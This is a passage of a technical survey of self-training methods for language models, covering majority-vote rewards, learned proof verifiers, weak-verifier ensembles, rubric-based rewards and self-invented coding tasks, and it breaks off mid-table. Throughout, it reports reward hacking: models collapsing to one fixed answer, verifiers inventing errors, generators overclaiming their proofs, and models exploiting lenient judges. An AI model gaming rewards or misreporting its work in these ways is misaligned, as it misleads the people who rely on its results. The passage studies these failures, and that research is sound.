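R-Zero changes both the questions and the labels, so their effects are hard to separate. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used human-written problems with the answers hidden. At each training step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems, and reinforcement learning rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. A second model was trained the same way, except that it was rewarded for matching the true answers.

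At first, training on majority-vote labels improved the model at nearly the same rate as training on true labels. On two of the three training sets, drawn from MATH and from past papers of the AIME, an American competition, voting essentially matched the best scores from true labels. Training on the voted labels roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on competition problems that were not in the training data.

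The third set, DAPO, has about 17,400 mostly harder problems. The model trained on majority-vote labels peaked there after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy that true labels eventually produced. Its accuracy then collapsed while its reward jumped. Accuracy collapsed similarly on MATH after more than two passes through the data.

After the collapse, the model responded to almost every problem with nearly random text followed by the same final answer. This is reward hacking. If all 32 answers agree, all 32 earn the full reward, so the model can maximize its reward by giving one fixed answer to everything, which is easier to learn than competition mathematics.

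#### Delaying the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues found that a small set of problems with known answers was enough to stop training in time. They held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and stopped when accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at almost the same step. The loop is no longer fully closed because it uses some true answers, but it needs far fewer than ordinary training does.

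They also tried taking all the labels from the original model's votes before training began, so the model could no longer increase its reward by changing the majority answer. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as with updated labels. In this experiment, labels from an improving solver were not noticeably more useful. The model seems to have benefited mostly from learning to give, on the first attempt, answers that the original model could already find by voting.

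The third remedy was to train on only the easiest third of DAPO. Shafayat and colleagues selected these problems either by the original model's true solve rate or by how often its answers agreed, a measure that needs no answer key. Both methods prevented collapse through three passes and brought performance close to that of training on the full set with true labels. This result raises a concern about systems like R-Zero, whose proposer earns more for questions that the solver answers less consistently.

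### When agreement tracks correctness

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explained the early gains and the later collapse with one argument. In the ideal version of the update, each round multiplies the odds of the most common answer by a fixed factor:

new odds = old odds × e^(1/β)

Here β has the same role as in the earlier formulas. If the factor is 3, the most common answer's share grows from 40% to 95% in three rounds, whether or not that answer is right. The share of correct answers grew at the same rate in the worked example with fresh errors. He and colleagues proved that the leading answer's share approaches 100% if the leading answer never changes and every update raises its share. Training by majority vote is therefore a form of sharpening, and whether it helps depends on whether the leading answer is right.

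To see this on individual problems, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH problems. They rewarded confidence, measured by the probability the model assigned to its own text, instead of agreement between answers. Two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model only grew more certain of its original answer.

In much larger runs, He et al. found the same pattern as Shafayat et al. They tested majority voting and four confidence rewards with the same model on DAPO, varying four training settings for each. Performance rose and then fell in nearly every case. Even with the most stable combination of settings they could find, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

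#### Differences between models

How long the gains last depends heavily on the model. The reward accuracy of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters fell to nearly zero by step 200, meaning that its votes almost never rewarded the answers that the true labels would have. A version trained further on worked solutions stayed above 80% throughout. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, and further training on worked solutions only delayed its collapse.

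He et al. propose using the step at which a model collapses as a test of its potential. Among seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training with true labels. The test used less than a fifth as many tokens as that training. They describe the test as needing no true answers, but define collapse as reward accuracy below 1%, which requires true answers to calculate.

#### Small sets of problems

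The number of problems also affects whether training collapses. In 600-step runs, models trained on 512 or more problems collapsed, but those trained on 32 or 128 did not. He et al. think that a small set lets the model settle on an answer to each problem without changing its general behaviour. Once all its answers to a problem agree, they earn the same reward and the training signal disappears. Majority voting is therefore safer for adapting a model to one short test than for extended training.

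He and colleagues also trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority vote was nearly always wrong before training, using those votes as labels. The model became certain of the wrong answers, yet its accuracy on other competition problems rose. This makes benchmark gains harder to interpret, because training on votes can improve a model without giving it correct information about the training problems. Some of the benefit may come from learning the expected answer format, a source of early gains according to other research they cite.

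### Questions drawn from documents

If a model's agreement with itself is unreliable on hard questions, the answers could come from documents instead. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used a collection of 20,000 mathematical and general documents. The same model acts as the proposer, which reads a passage and writes a question whose answer the passage supports, and as the solver, which answers the question without seeing the passage.

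The proposer's reward is highest when half of the solver's eight answers match the answer from the document. R-Zero's target is similar, but matching against the document comes closer to measuring the true solve rate. If the solver repeats one wrong answer every time, none of its answers match and the proposer gets almost no reward. The label can still be wrong, because the proposer can misread the passage or write an ambiguous question.

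Given a passage about the scale of the solar system, the proposer asked early in training for the diameter of the Moon, which the passage states. Later in training, it described an alien moon that produces perfect eclipses and asked for the distance to the star. The answer was still a number from the passage, but finding it required comparing the apparent sizes of the moon and the star.

To measure this change, Liu and colleagues froze each role in turn at step 200. The proposer's questions became harder as it continued to train, and the frozen solver's success rate on them fell from 55% to 35%. The solver also improved with further training, raising its success rate on the frozen proposer's questions from 55% to 85%.

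The next table gives average scores on 11 mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks. In the fourth column, a fixed model with 32 billion parameters wrote the questions.

| Model | Before | R-Zero | Larger fixed proposer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker 3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker 8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

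SPICE did best with all four models. In a separate comparison on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, removing the documents lowered the score from 43.9 to 40.7. Changing the proposer's reward to R-Zero's version lowered the score less, from 44.9 to 43.6.

Comparisons between methods are more reliable here than comparisons with the original model. Liu and colleagues measured the original 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 at 72.6% on GSM8K, while Huang, Yu and colleagues measured it at 87.8%. After R-Zero training, both groups measured more than 90%. The apparent gain from R-Zero is about 18 points in one paper and 4 in the other. Different prompts or answer formats probably explain much of this discrepancy.

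### Guidance from human examples

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) keeps R-Zero's voting but adds human examples. Its system, R-Few, shows the proposer zero to five of these examples for each question it writes. The solver trains on a mixture of human and invented questions, concentrating on those of medium difficulty, and its reward gives more weight to the human ones.

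The examples came from WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. Yu and colleagues used either 1% of it (about 2,300 examples) or 5% (about 11,600). The scores below are averages over nine benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
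| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner, all of the human data | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Few with 5% of the data beat R-Zero by 2.5 to 3 points. With the larger model, it also slightly outperformed General-Reasoner, which was trained on the full set. The SPICE scores come from the SPICE paper, so small differences from that row mean little. No baseline was trained on the 1% or 5% alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much of R-Few's advantage comes from better invented questions and how much from the human answers.

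The examples did change what the proposer wrote. R-Few's questions became harder while their length and variety stayed steady. In R-Zero, a measure of variety based on pairs of neighbouring words fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 steps. It later recovered, mainly because the questions had become much longer. Yu and colleagues regard this lengthening as reward hacking, since a long-winded question can be difficult without requiring deeper reasoning.

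### Longer runs

R-Zero's original experiments lasted only a few rounds. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, continued the loop for 15 rounds with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. They tested the model on 500 held-out MATH problems, marking an answer correct only if it exactly matched the official one.

| Round | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Different correct solutions per problem |
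|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

The decline was much larger than the small drop that Huang, Yu and colleagues had seen. Pass@8 fell along with pass@1, so the model could no longer find some solutions that it had previously found within a few attempts. It concentrated on fewer solutions and more of its answers were wrong, whereas sharpening towards right answers would have raised pass@1.

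Wang and colleagues looked for a warning sign of declining accuracy that needs no answer key. After each round, they trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measured how much harder the next round's text was for it to predict. By the third round, the new text was no harder to predict than the old. Accuracy peaked one round later. With the other self-training methods they tested, accuracy also rose, levelled off and declined, and the warning came one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping when the measure stayed low for two rounds raised the average final accuracy across these runs from 39.0% to 46.3%, less than a percentage point below the best checkpoints.

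These runs did not include SPICE or R-Few, so they don't test whether outside material prevents the decline. Yu and colleagues trained their solver for 100 steps. Liu and colleagues ran SPICE for 640 steps without reporting a collapse, but training on votes alone had also lasted 400 to 600 steps on DAPO before declining, and about 1,000 in He and colleagues' most stable run. The comparison is rough because steps differ in size between experiments. SPICE also had only 20,000 documents, and at 128 questions per step it used each one about four times. A much longer run would show whether the proposer can keep finding useful questions in the same passages.

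Wang and colleagues found that outside data could help once a loop had stalled. After their stopping rule ended self-training, they selected external examples that resembled the questions the solver was getting wrong. Training on these further raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score, from 53.6 to 55.7.

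## Proofs graded by a trained verifier

A majority vote works only on answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. Two correct proofs of the same theorem may share almost no sentences, so a program can't count matching answers. Checking the last line doesn't help either, because the problem already states the conclusion. Some systems write proofs in a formal language that a program can check, but people write most mathematics in ordinary language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to grade proofs written in ordinary language, then used the grades to train a model that writes them.

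They found that models trained only to reach correct final answers graded proofs poorly and often accepted ones with obvious logical flaws. These models had no useful discriminator-generator gap to start from, so the researchers had to create one.

### Training the verifier

The researchers collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and mathematical experts graded a sample of them on a three-point scale:

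- **1** for a complete and rigorous proof
- **0.5** for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or missing details
- **0** for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a model solution, then lists the errors it finds and gives a score. Reinforcement learning rewards it for matching the expert:

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

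This reward has a loophole because it ignores the errors the verifier lists. If a proof deserves a 0, the verifier can get full reward by giving it a 0 and listing errors that don't exist. To close the loophole, experts graded a set of the verifier's criticisms, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on those grades. It checks whether the reported errors exist and whether they justify the score. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score supported by made-up errors earned little.

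On held-out proofs, the average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The same meta-verifier produced these ratings and supplied the training reward, so part of the rise could come from criticisms that it rates higher but that are no better.

### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

The generator trains on the same contest problems, with the verifier's score as its reward. When the researchers asked an early version to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found errors. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

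reward = 0.76 × verifier's score for the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-score × rating of the self-assessment

The accuracy of the self-score is 1 minus its distance from the verifier's score. The rating comes from meta-verification, and the table shows the reward when the rating is 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
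| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

When a proof has failed, the generator receives about a quarter of the full reward if it reports the failure and nothing if it reports success. It gets the most reward by finding and fixing its errors before it finishes.

However, the reward measures honesty by agreement with the verifier, which can be wrong. If the verifier misses a fatal error in a proof, a generator that gives itself a 0 receives a reward of 0.76, while one that claims the proof is perfect receives 1.00. Training would then teach the generator to overlook the same error.

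### Reopening the gap

As the generator improves, its remaining errors get subtler and the verifier catches fewer of them, so the gap closes. The central idea of *DeepSeekMath-V2* is to reopen it by improving the verifier as well. That requires correct grades for the generator's newest proofs, which are the hardest to grade. At first, experts supplied these grades, with the verifier's criticisms to help them. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced the experts:

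1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports errors, the model checks that report several times. The report counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If enough valid reports give the proof the lowest score that any analysis gave it, that score becomes the label.
4. If no report of an error turns out to be valid, the label is 1.
5. The developer discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

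Using more computation to repeat the analysis makes missed errors less likely. If a single analysis finds a certain error 20% of the time, eight independent analyses will all miss it 17% of the time, and 64 will all miss it less than once in a million. But repetition also produces more false alarms. If 5% of the analyses of a correct proof report an error that isn't there, 64 analyses will produce at least one false alarm for 96% of correct proofs. The second step has to remove these false alarms. It relies on another gap, which is that confirming an error someone has pointed out is easier than finding it.

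Training on the new labels teaches the verifier to catch errors in one analysis that previously took many analyses to catch. This resembles sharpening, applied to judging instead of answering.

#### Can extra computation keep doing this?

Extra computation helps only with errors that the verifier sometimes finds. If an analysis catches an error 1% of the time, 64 analyses still miss it about half the time. If the verifier never catches the error, the procedure labels the flawed proof as correct no matter how many analyses it runs, and the next verifier learns to accept it.

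Shared weights make such blind spots more likely, as they do in a closed loop. Each round's generator starts as a copy of the verifier, and the next verifier starts from a model that can both write and grade proofs. In the fully automatic rounds, no expert corrects the errors they share.

Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks, but give no rate of agreement. They test the finished model and do not track the size of the gap from round to round. The method worked for two rounds without new human grades, but that is little evidence of whether it would work for twenty.

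People wrote the contest problems and the grading guidelines, and they graded proofs and criticisms until the last two rounds. The loop improves the proofs and the grading, but it does not produce the harder problems that an improving generator needs.

### Competition results

For the hardest problems, the finished generator wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of the analyses, and wrote a revised proof for every pair. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 analyses, up to a limit of 16 times. Experts graded the best proof for each problem.

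| Contest | Problems fully solved | Points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (for undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two results were at gold-medal level. On the Putnam, the model scored 118 out of 120, and the best human competitor had scored 90.

These results are also evidence about how well the verification worked. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 analyses, and on most of the others the model identified real errors in its own attempts. The sample is small, at 24 problems, but the experts' grades did not depend on the verifier. The results reflect both training and a very large search, so they do not show how much the training loop contributed.

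On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without any search. This comparison is weaker because DeepSeek's own final verifier graded the proofs, and of the three models only DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to satisfy such a verifier.

### Combining weak verifiers

A developer can run many different verifiers instead of running one verifier 64 times. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 publicly available models with up to 72 billion parameters. Some were reward models, which output a numerical score, and others were ordinary language models that the researchers prompted for a verdict. The system, called Weaver, selects among finished answers and does not train the generator.

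Weaver gives more weight to more accurate verifiers, and it estimates their accuracy using true labels for only 1% of the questions. It assumes that verifiers make mistakes independently, so two verifiers agree more often than chance only because both judgments depend on whether the answer is correct. Weaver uses the labels to roughly estimate how many answers are correct. It combines that estimate with the rates of agreement between all pairs of verifiers to calculate how often each one accepts right and wrong answers.

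Weaver then combines the verdicts with Bayes' rule. Acceptance by the verifier in the worked example triples the odds that an answer is right, which raises a 40% chance to 67%. If three such verifiers accept the answer and their mistakes are independent, the odds rise 27-fold, and the 40% chance becomes 95%. If all three always make the same mistakes, the second and third add nothing, and the chance stays at 67%.

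In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets: MATH500, graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and two collections of academic questions (MMLU).

| Way of choosing an answer | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
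| Ten leading reward models, equal weights | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver achieved 82% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought. Its average score was slightly above the 86.7% of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model of the time. Weighting mattered, because ten leading reward models with equal weights barely beat taking the first answer. Having a model repeatedly check its own answers did no better than taking the first one.

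Saad-Falcon and colleagues use "generation-verification gap" to mean the difference between the last two rows, which is the amount that selection fails to recover. A smaller gap is better under this definition, whereas a larger gap as Song and colleagues define it gives a model more to learn from.

The gains shrank as the researchers added verifiers, because the models had similar biases on hard questions. Weaver also had trouble with a set of difficult olympiad problems where few of the sampled answers were correct. Adding verifiers therefore has much the same limits as running one verifier repeatedly, though different models probably share fewer blind spots than 64 copies of one model.

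Running 33 verifiers on every answer takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy with a tiny fraction of the compute. They suggest using such scores as training labels, which would make Weaver part of a loop like DeepSeek's, but they did not test this.

### How good a verifier has to be

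On a fixed set of tasks, even a weak verifier can be good enough. In Rad and colleagues' theory, any verifier with a Youden's J above zero is sufficient. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems while randomly reversing some of the verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on its first attempt.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
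|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

Accuracy was still rising when these runs ended, so they were too short to test the prediction that, when J is positive, errors only slow learning.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ, and Rad and colleagues conclude that accepting wrong answers is more dangerous than rejecting right ones. Their equations suggest that this depends on the difficulty of the problem, and that false acceptances do the most harm on hard problems. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the speed of learning is proportional to J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the model solves a problem 13% of the time, the strict verifier, which rejects 70% of right answers and every wrong one, rewards only 4% of attempts, while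 the lenient verifier rewards 74%. The standard deviation is much smaller with the strict verifier, so the model learns about 2.3 times as fast. The two verifiers are equally good at a solve rate of 50%, and above that the lenient one is better.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured the effect of random errors in more detail. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and tested it on 90 others, scoring it by the share of software tests its programs passed. Training with correct verdicts raised the score from about 49% to 89%. Reversing up to 20% of the verdicts lowered the final score by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two. Reversing 40% lowered it substantially. Reversing a share n of verdicts gives a J of 1 − 2n, so J was 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 at these three noise levels.

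The margins of error are wider than these differences. For 20% noise, the plausible range runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues therefore don't claim any particular noise level is safe.

The errors were also especially harmless because each one reversed the verdicts on all the sampled answers to a problem at once. The model then took a step in exactly the wrong direction, but with 20% noise it took four correct steps for every wrong one. When the researchers instead reversed 10% of the verdicts separately for each answer, the final score was about two points lower than with whole-group reversals. Separate errors scramble the ranking of answers within a group, which the update depends on. This comparison is based on few runs.

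### Errors that a model can exploit

A real verifier's errors usually depend on the answer rather than occurring at random, so a model can learn to write the answers that the verifier wrongly accepts.

Plesner and colleagues saw signs of this when they had a language model predict the results of software tests instead of running them. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the trained model's best score was 87%, compared with 90% with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, the score peaked early at 70% and fell to 65%, while the rewards from the verifier kept rising. Both verifiers recognised more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one's approvals were correct less often. They did only one run with each verifier.

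Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how the errors grow in a larger experiment, reported in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions, using a verifier that checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria such as the facts that a good answer should mention. Every 25 steps, they counted how many of the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger models.

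| Verifier | Subject | New credits rejected by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel on only 17% of the medical criteria. Random errors at about that rate lowered the score of Plesner and colleagues' model by less than a point. Here, the medical model's score on a separate health benchmark peaked at step 200, and a quarter of the gain was gone by step 450. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but an error rate measured before training was again a poor guide to how training would turn out.

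GPT-4o-mini typically erred by giving credit when an answer met only one part of a two-part criterion, implied something without stating it, or merely mentioned the right topic. The stronger verifier made the same kinds of error about a seventh as often.

Averages can also hide errors that a model keeps exploiting. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, faulty programs did not spread even with twice as much training, but close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs. These buggy programs were concentrated on a predictable set of tasks.

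Models can still learn to exploit a more capable judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models easily exploited judges that did not reason before deciding. Models trained with judges that did reason scored much better, but they had partly learned to write answers that also deceived other language-model judges.

DeepSeek's procedure targets this kind of error by retraining the verifier on the generator's latest proofs. Retraining can correct a weakness that the generator has begun to exploit, as long as at least some of the repeated analyses identify the problem.

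### Rubrics for writing and advice

For open-ended tasks, the rubric itself can be the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical model with the one trained using the stronger verifier. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when judging without it. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something in the answer, and only 9% was for accuracy or avoiding something. The trained model had learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Better verification cannot fix this, because the verifier was already applying the rubric largely as written.

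One way to avoid rubrics is to turn writing into a game with a known answer. In *From RLVR to RLSVR*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had several copies of a model summarise the same text, but hid part of it from one copy. The copies then voted on which one had the incomplete text. A program can check exactly whether a vote is right, but the reward for writing still depends on the other copies' votes, and is higher for a copy that attracts less suspicion.

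*Rubric Curriculum RL* keeps the rubric but changes how training uses it. The paper first tests whether a gap exists in creative writing, using GPT-5.2's preferences to measure quality. When Qwen3 models chose the best of several of their own stories, GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen story to a random one more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one.

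In training, the model writes eight stories for each prompt. A frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs on one criterion, such as plot or character, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Every 100 steps the developer adds a criterion, which receives half of the weight, while the earlier ones share the rest. The researchers chose this pace because, when they trained on single criteria for 200 steps, scores on the chosen criterion kept improving but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

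The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model's stories to the original model's.

| | Whole rubric from the start | Criteria added gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Judge scores each story separately | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Judge compares pairs of stories | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Most of the improvement came from comparing stories instead of scoring them separately. One likely reason is that every comparison has a loser, so a lenient judge cannot raise every story's reward. Adding criteria gradually helped less, and adding them in three random orders worked about as well as using the original order. But adding them gradually seemed to make longer training worthwhile, since the full method was still improving after 1,000 steps, whereas training with separate scores and a fixed rubric levelled off within a few hundred.

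Three professional annotators confirmed the result. Each compared 500 pairs of stories, and together they preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. They gave an overall preference as well as judging individual criteria, so this test could have detected the kind of decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

Unlike DeepSeek's verifier, the judge in this method never improves. New criteria keep the training going instead. The experiments used 13 criteria written by people, enough for 1,300 steps at this pace.

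## Invented coding tasks checked by running programs

If an invented problem is about a computer program, the developer can check answers by running the program instead of relying on a vote or a trained grader. The result doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so a proposer can invent new problems without an answer key.

### One program, three kinds of task

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model to be both proposer and solver. Each task starts with a Python program, an input, and the output that the program gives for that input. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest:

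- **Deduction.** Given the program and the input, predict the output.
- **Abduction.** Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- **Induction.** Given a short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, write the program.

Suppose a program reverses a list and then removes the first item. In the deduction task, the solver is given the input [1, 2, 3], and the correct answer is [2, 1]. In the abduction task, the solver is given the output [2, 1] and must find an input that produces it. Both [1, 2, 3] and [1, 2, 99] are correct, so the computer checks the solver's input by running the program on it and comparing the result with [2, 1].

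For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and the computer runs the program on the input to get the output. For induction, the proposer takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and a description. The solver sees half of the resulting input-output pairs and writes a program, which the computer tests on the other half, so memorising the examples doesn't help.

Abduction and induction, like sudoku, are easier to check than to solve. In deduction, however, the computer finds the answer as easily as it checks one, and the solver learns to imitate the computer.

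Before a task enters training, the computer checks that the program runs without errors, avoids a list of risky software packages, and gives the same output twice. The proposer's reward then depends on the solve rate:

reward = 1 − solve rate, or 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails

A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one it gets right half the time earns 0.5. The solve rate here counts only correct answers, whereas R-Zero's proposer earned the most when half the solver's answers agreed, whether or not they were right.

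The table shows average scores on standard tests of coding and mathematics. The first three models are versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had trained specially on code.

| Starting model | Coding, before | Coding, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |
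| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter coder averaged 1.8 points higher across both subjects than the best comparable model trained on problems collected by people. On tests that resembled the training tasks, the smallest model stopped improving after about 200 steps, while the two larger coders were still improving.

Training the proposer contributed little, and task variety mattered more. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the overall score of the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell from 46.8 to 45.4. The score fell to 43.3 when they used only deduction tasks, and to 43.8 when the proposer's prompt left out examples of earlier tasks and the instruction to write something different.

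#### What "zero data" leaves out

The "zero" in the title refers only to data collected for this stage of training, since the models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text and code. The researchers supplied just one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the method would work without it.

Much of the improvement probably came from that earlier learning. Mathematics scores rose far more than coding scores, although the invented tasks were all about code. Alibaba's own assistant version of the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model averaged 46.7 on the same tests, and Absolute Zero reached 46.8 from the same base model. Self-play seems to have brought out about as much ability as Alibaba's ordinary further training did.

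Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) make the objection with a thought experiment in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. A person who could interact only with a Python interpreter might learn every detail of how Python behaves, but would not learn what real software projects contain. This is close to Gwern's question about where new information comes from. An interpreter can give unlimited correct answers, but only about the programs the model writes.

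### Which tasks enter, and how answers are scored

Absolute Zero uses program execution both to decide which tasks enter training and to score the answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated the two. They call the rule for admitting tasks a gate. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, to predict the output of invented Python programs, and varied three parts of the system:

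- **The gate.** With the gate on, a program enters training only if it runs and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, any proposal in a readable format enters.
- **The solver's reward.** The solver earns a reward either for matching the true output or for agreeing with itself. In the second case, each of its 16 answers earns the share of the 16 that are the same.
- **The proposer's reward.** The proposer earns the share of the solver's answers that are wrong, judged either by the true output or by the output that the proposer itself claimed.

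The table gives accuracy at the end of training. The last column shows the same experiment in a simplified programming language. Before training, the model scored 14% on Python and 53% on the simplified language.

| Gate | Solver rewarded for | Proposer judged by | Python | Simplified language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | True output | 67% | 63% |
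| On | Agreement | Its own claim | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | True output | Its own claim | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Agreement | Its own claim | 0.7% | 18% |

With the gate on, the model learned Python under every reward tested, even when the reward did not use the true outputs. Without the gate, accuracy fell almost to zero, even when the solver's reward was based on the true outputs. The ungated models also got worse at two related skills, finding inputs and writing code.

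#### How the ungated runs failed

The solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed in the same way as Shafayat and colleagues' model. A program that crashes has no correct output, but these solvers could still earn the full reward by agreeing on an output. Within about 200 steps, they were earning nearly the maximum reward, although their accuracy was near zero.

Pu and colleagues found that once the solver had settled on common answers, it received higher rewards on invalid tasks than on valid ones, because agreement is easiest on tasks with no right answer. Low rewards therefore did not limit the influence of invalid tasks.

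The runs that rewarded true outputs failed for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output can change from one run to the next, such as one that prints an unordered set of words. No solver can reliably predict that output, so the reward carried little information. This would explain a lack of progress better than it would explain a fall from 14% to below 1%, so it is probably incomplete.

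When the solver learned from agreement without a gate, judging the proposer by true outputs unexpectedly made the collapse faster. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They think this proposer wrote cleaner, better-structured programs, on which the solver's answers converged more easily. Both Python runs ended near zero, so they differed only in speed. In the simplified language, the run with this proposer ended higher, at 38% compared with 18%.

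#### The simplified language

Python alone could have caused the collapse, because the model had seen a lot of it in pretraining and the same value can print in more than one form. The simplified language removes these complications. It has 15 operations on integers, and every valid expression has exactly one answer. For example, MAX(ADD(x, y), ABS(x)) is 2 when x is 2 and y is −5.

Solvers rewarded for agreement still collapsed here without the gate, so Python's quirks did not cause the collapse. Solvers rewarded for true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy. The language did part of the gate's job, since each expression in it always gives the same output. These scores come from tests of 150 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

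#### A partly open gate

To test how strictly invalid tasks must be filtered out, Pu and colleagues let in a random share of them. They used agreement as the solver's reward and judged difficulty by the proposer's own claims.

| Invalid tasks admitted | Accuracy on predicting outputs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.4% |
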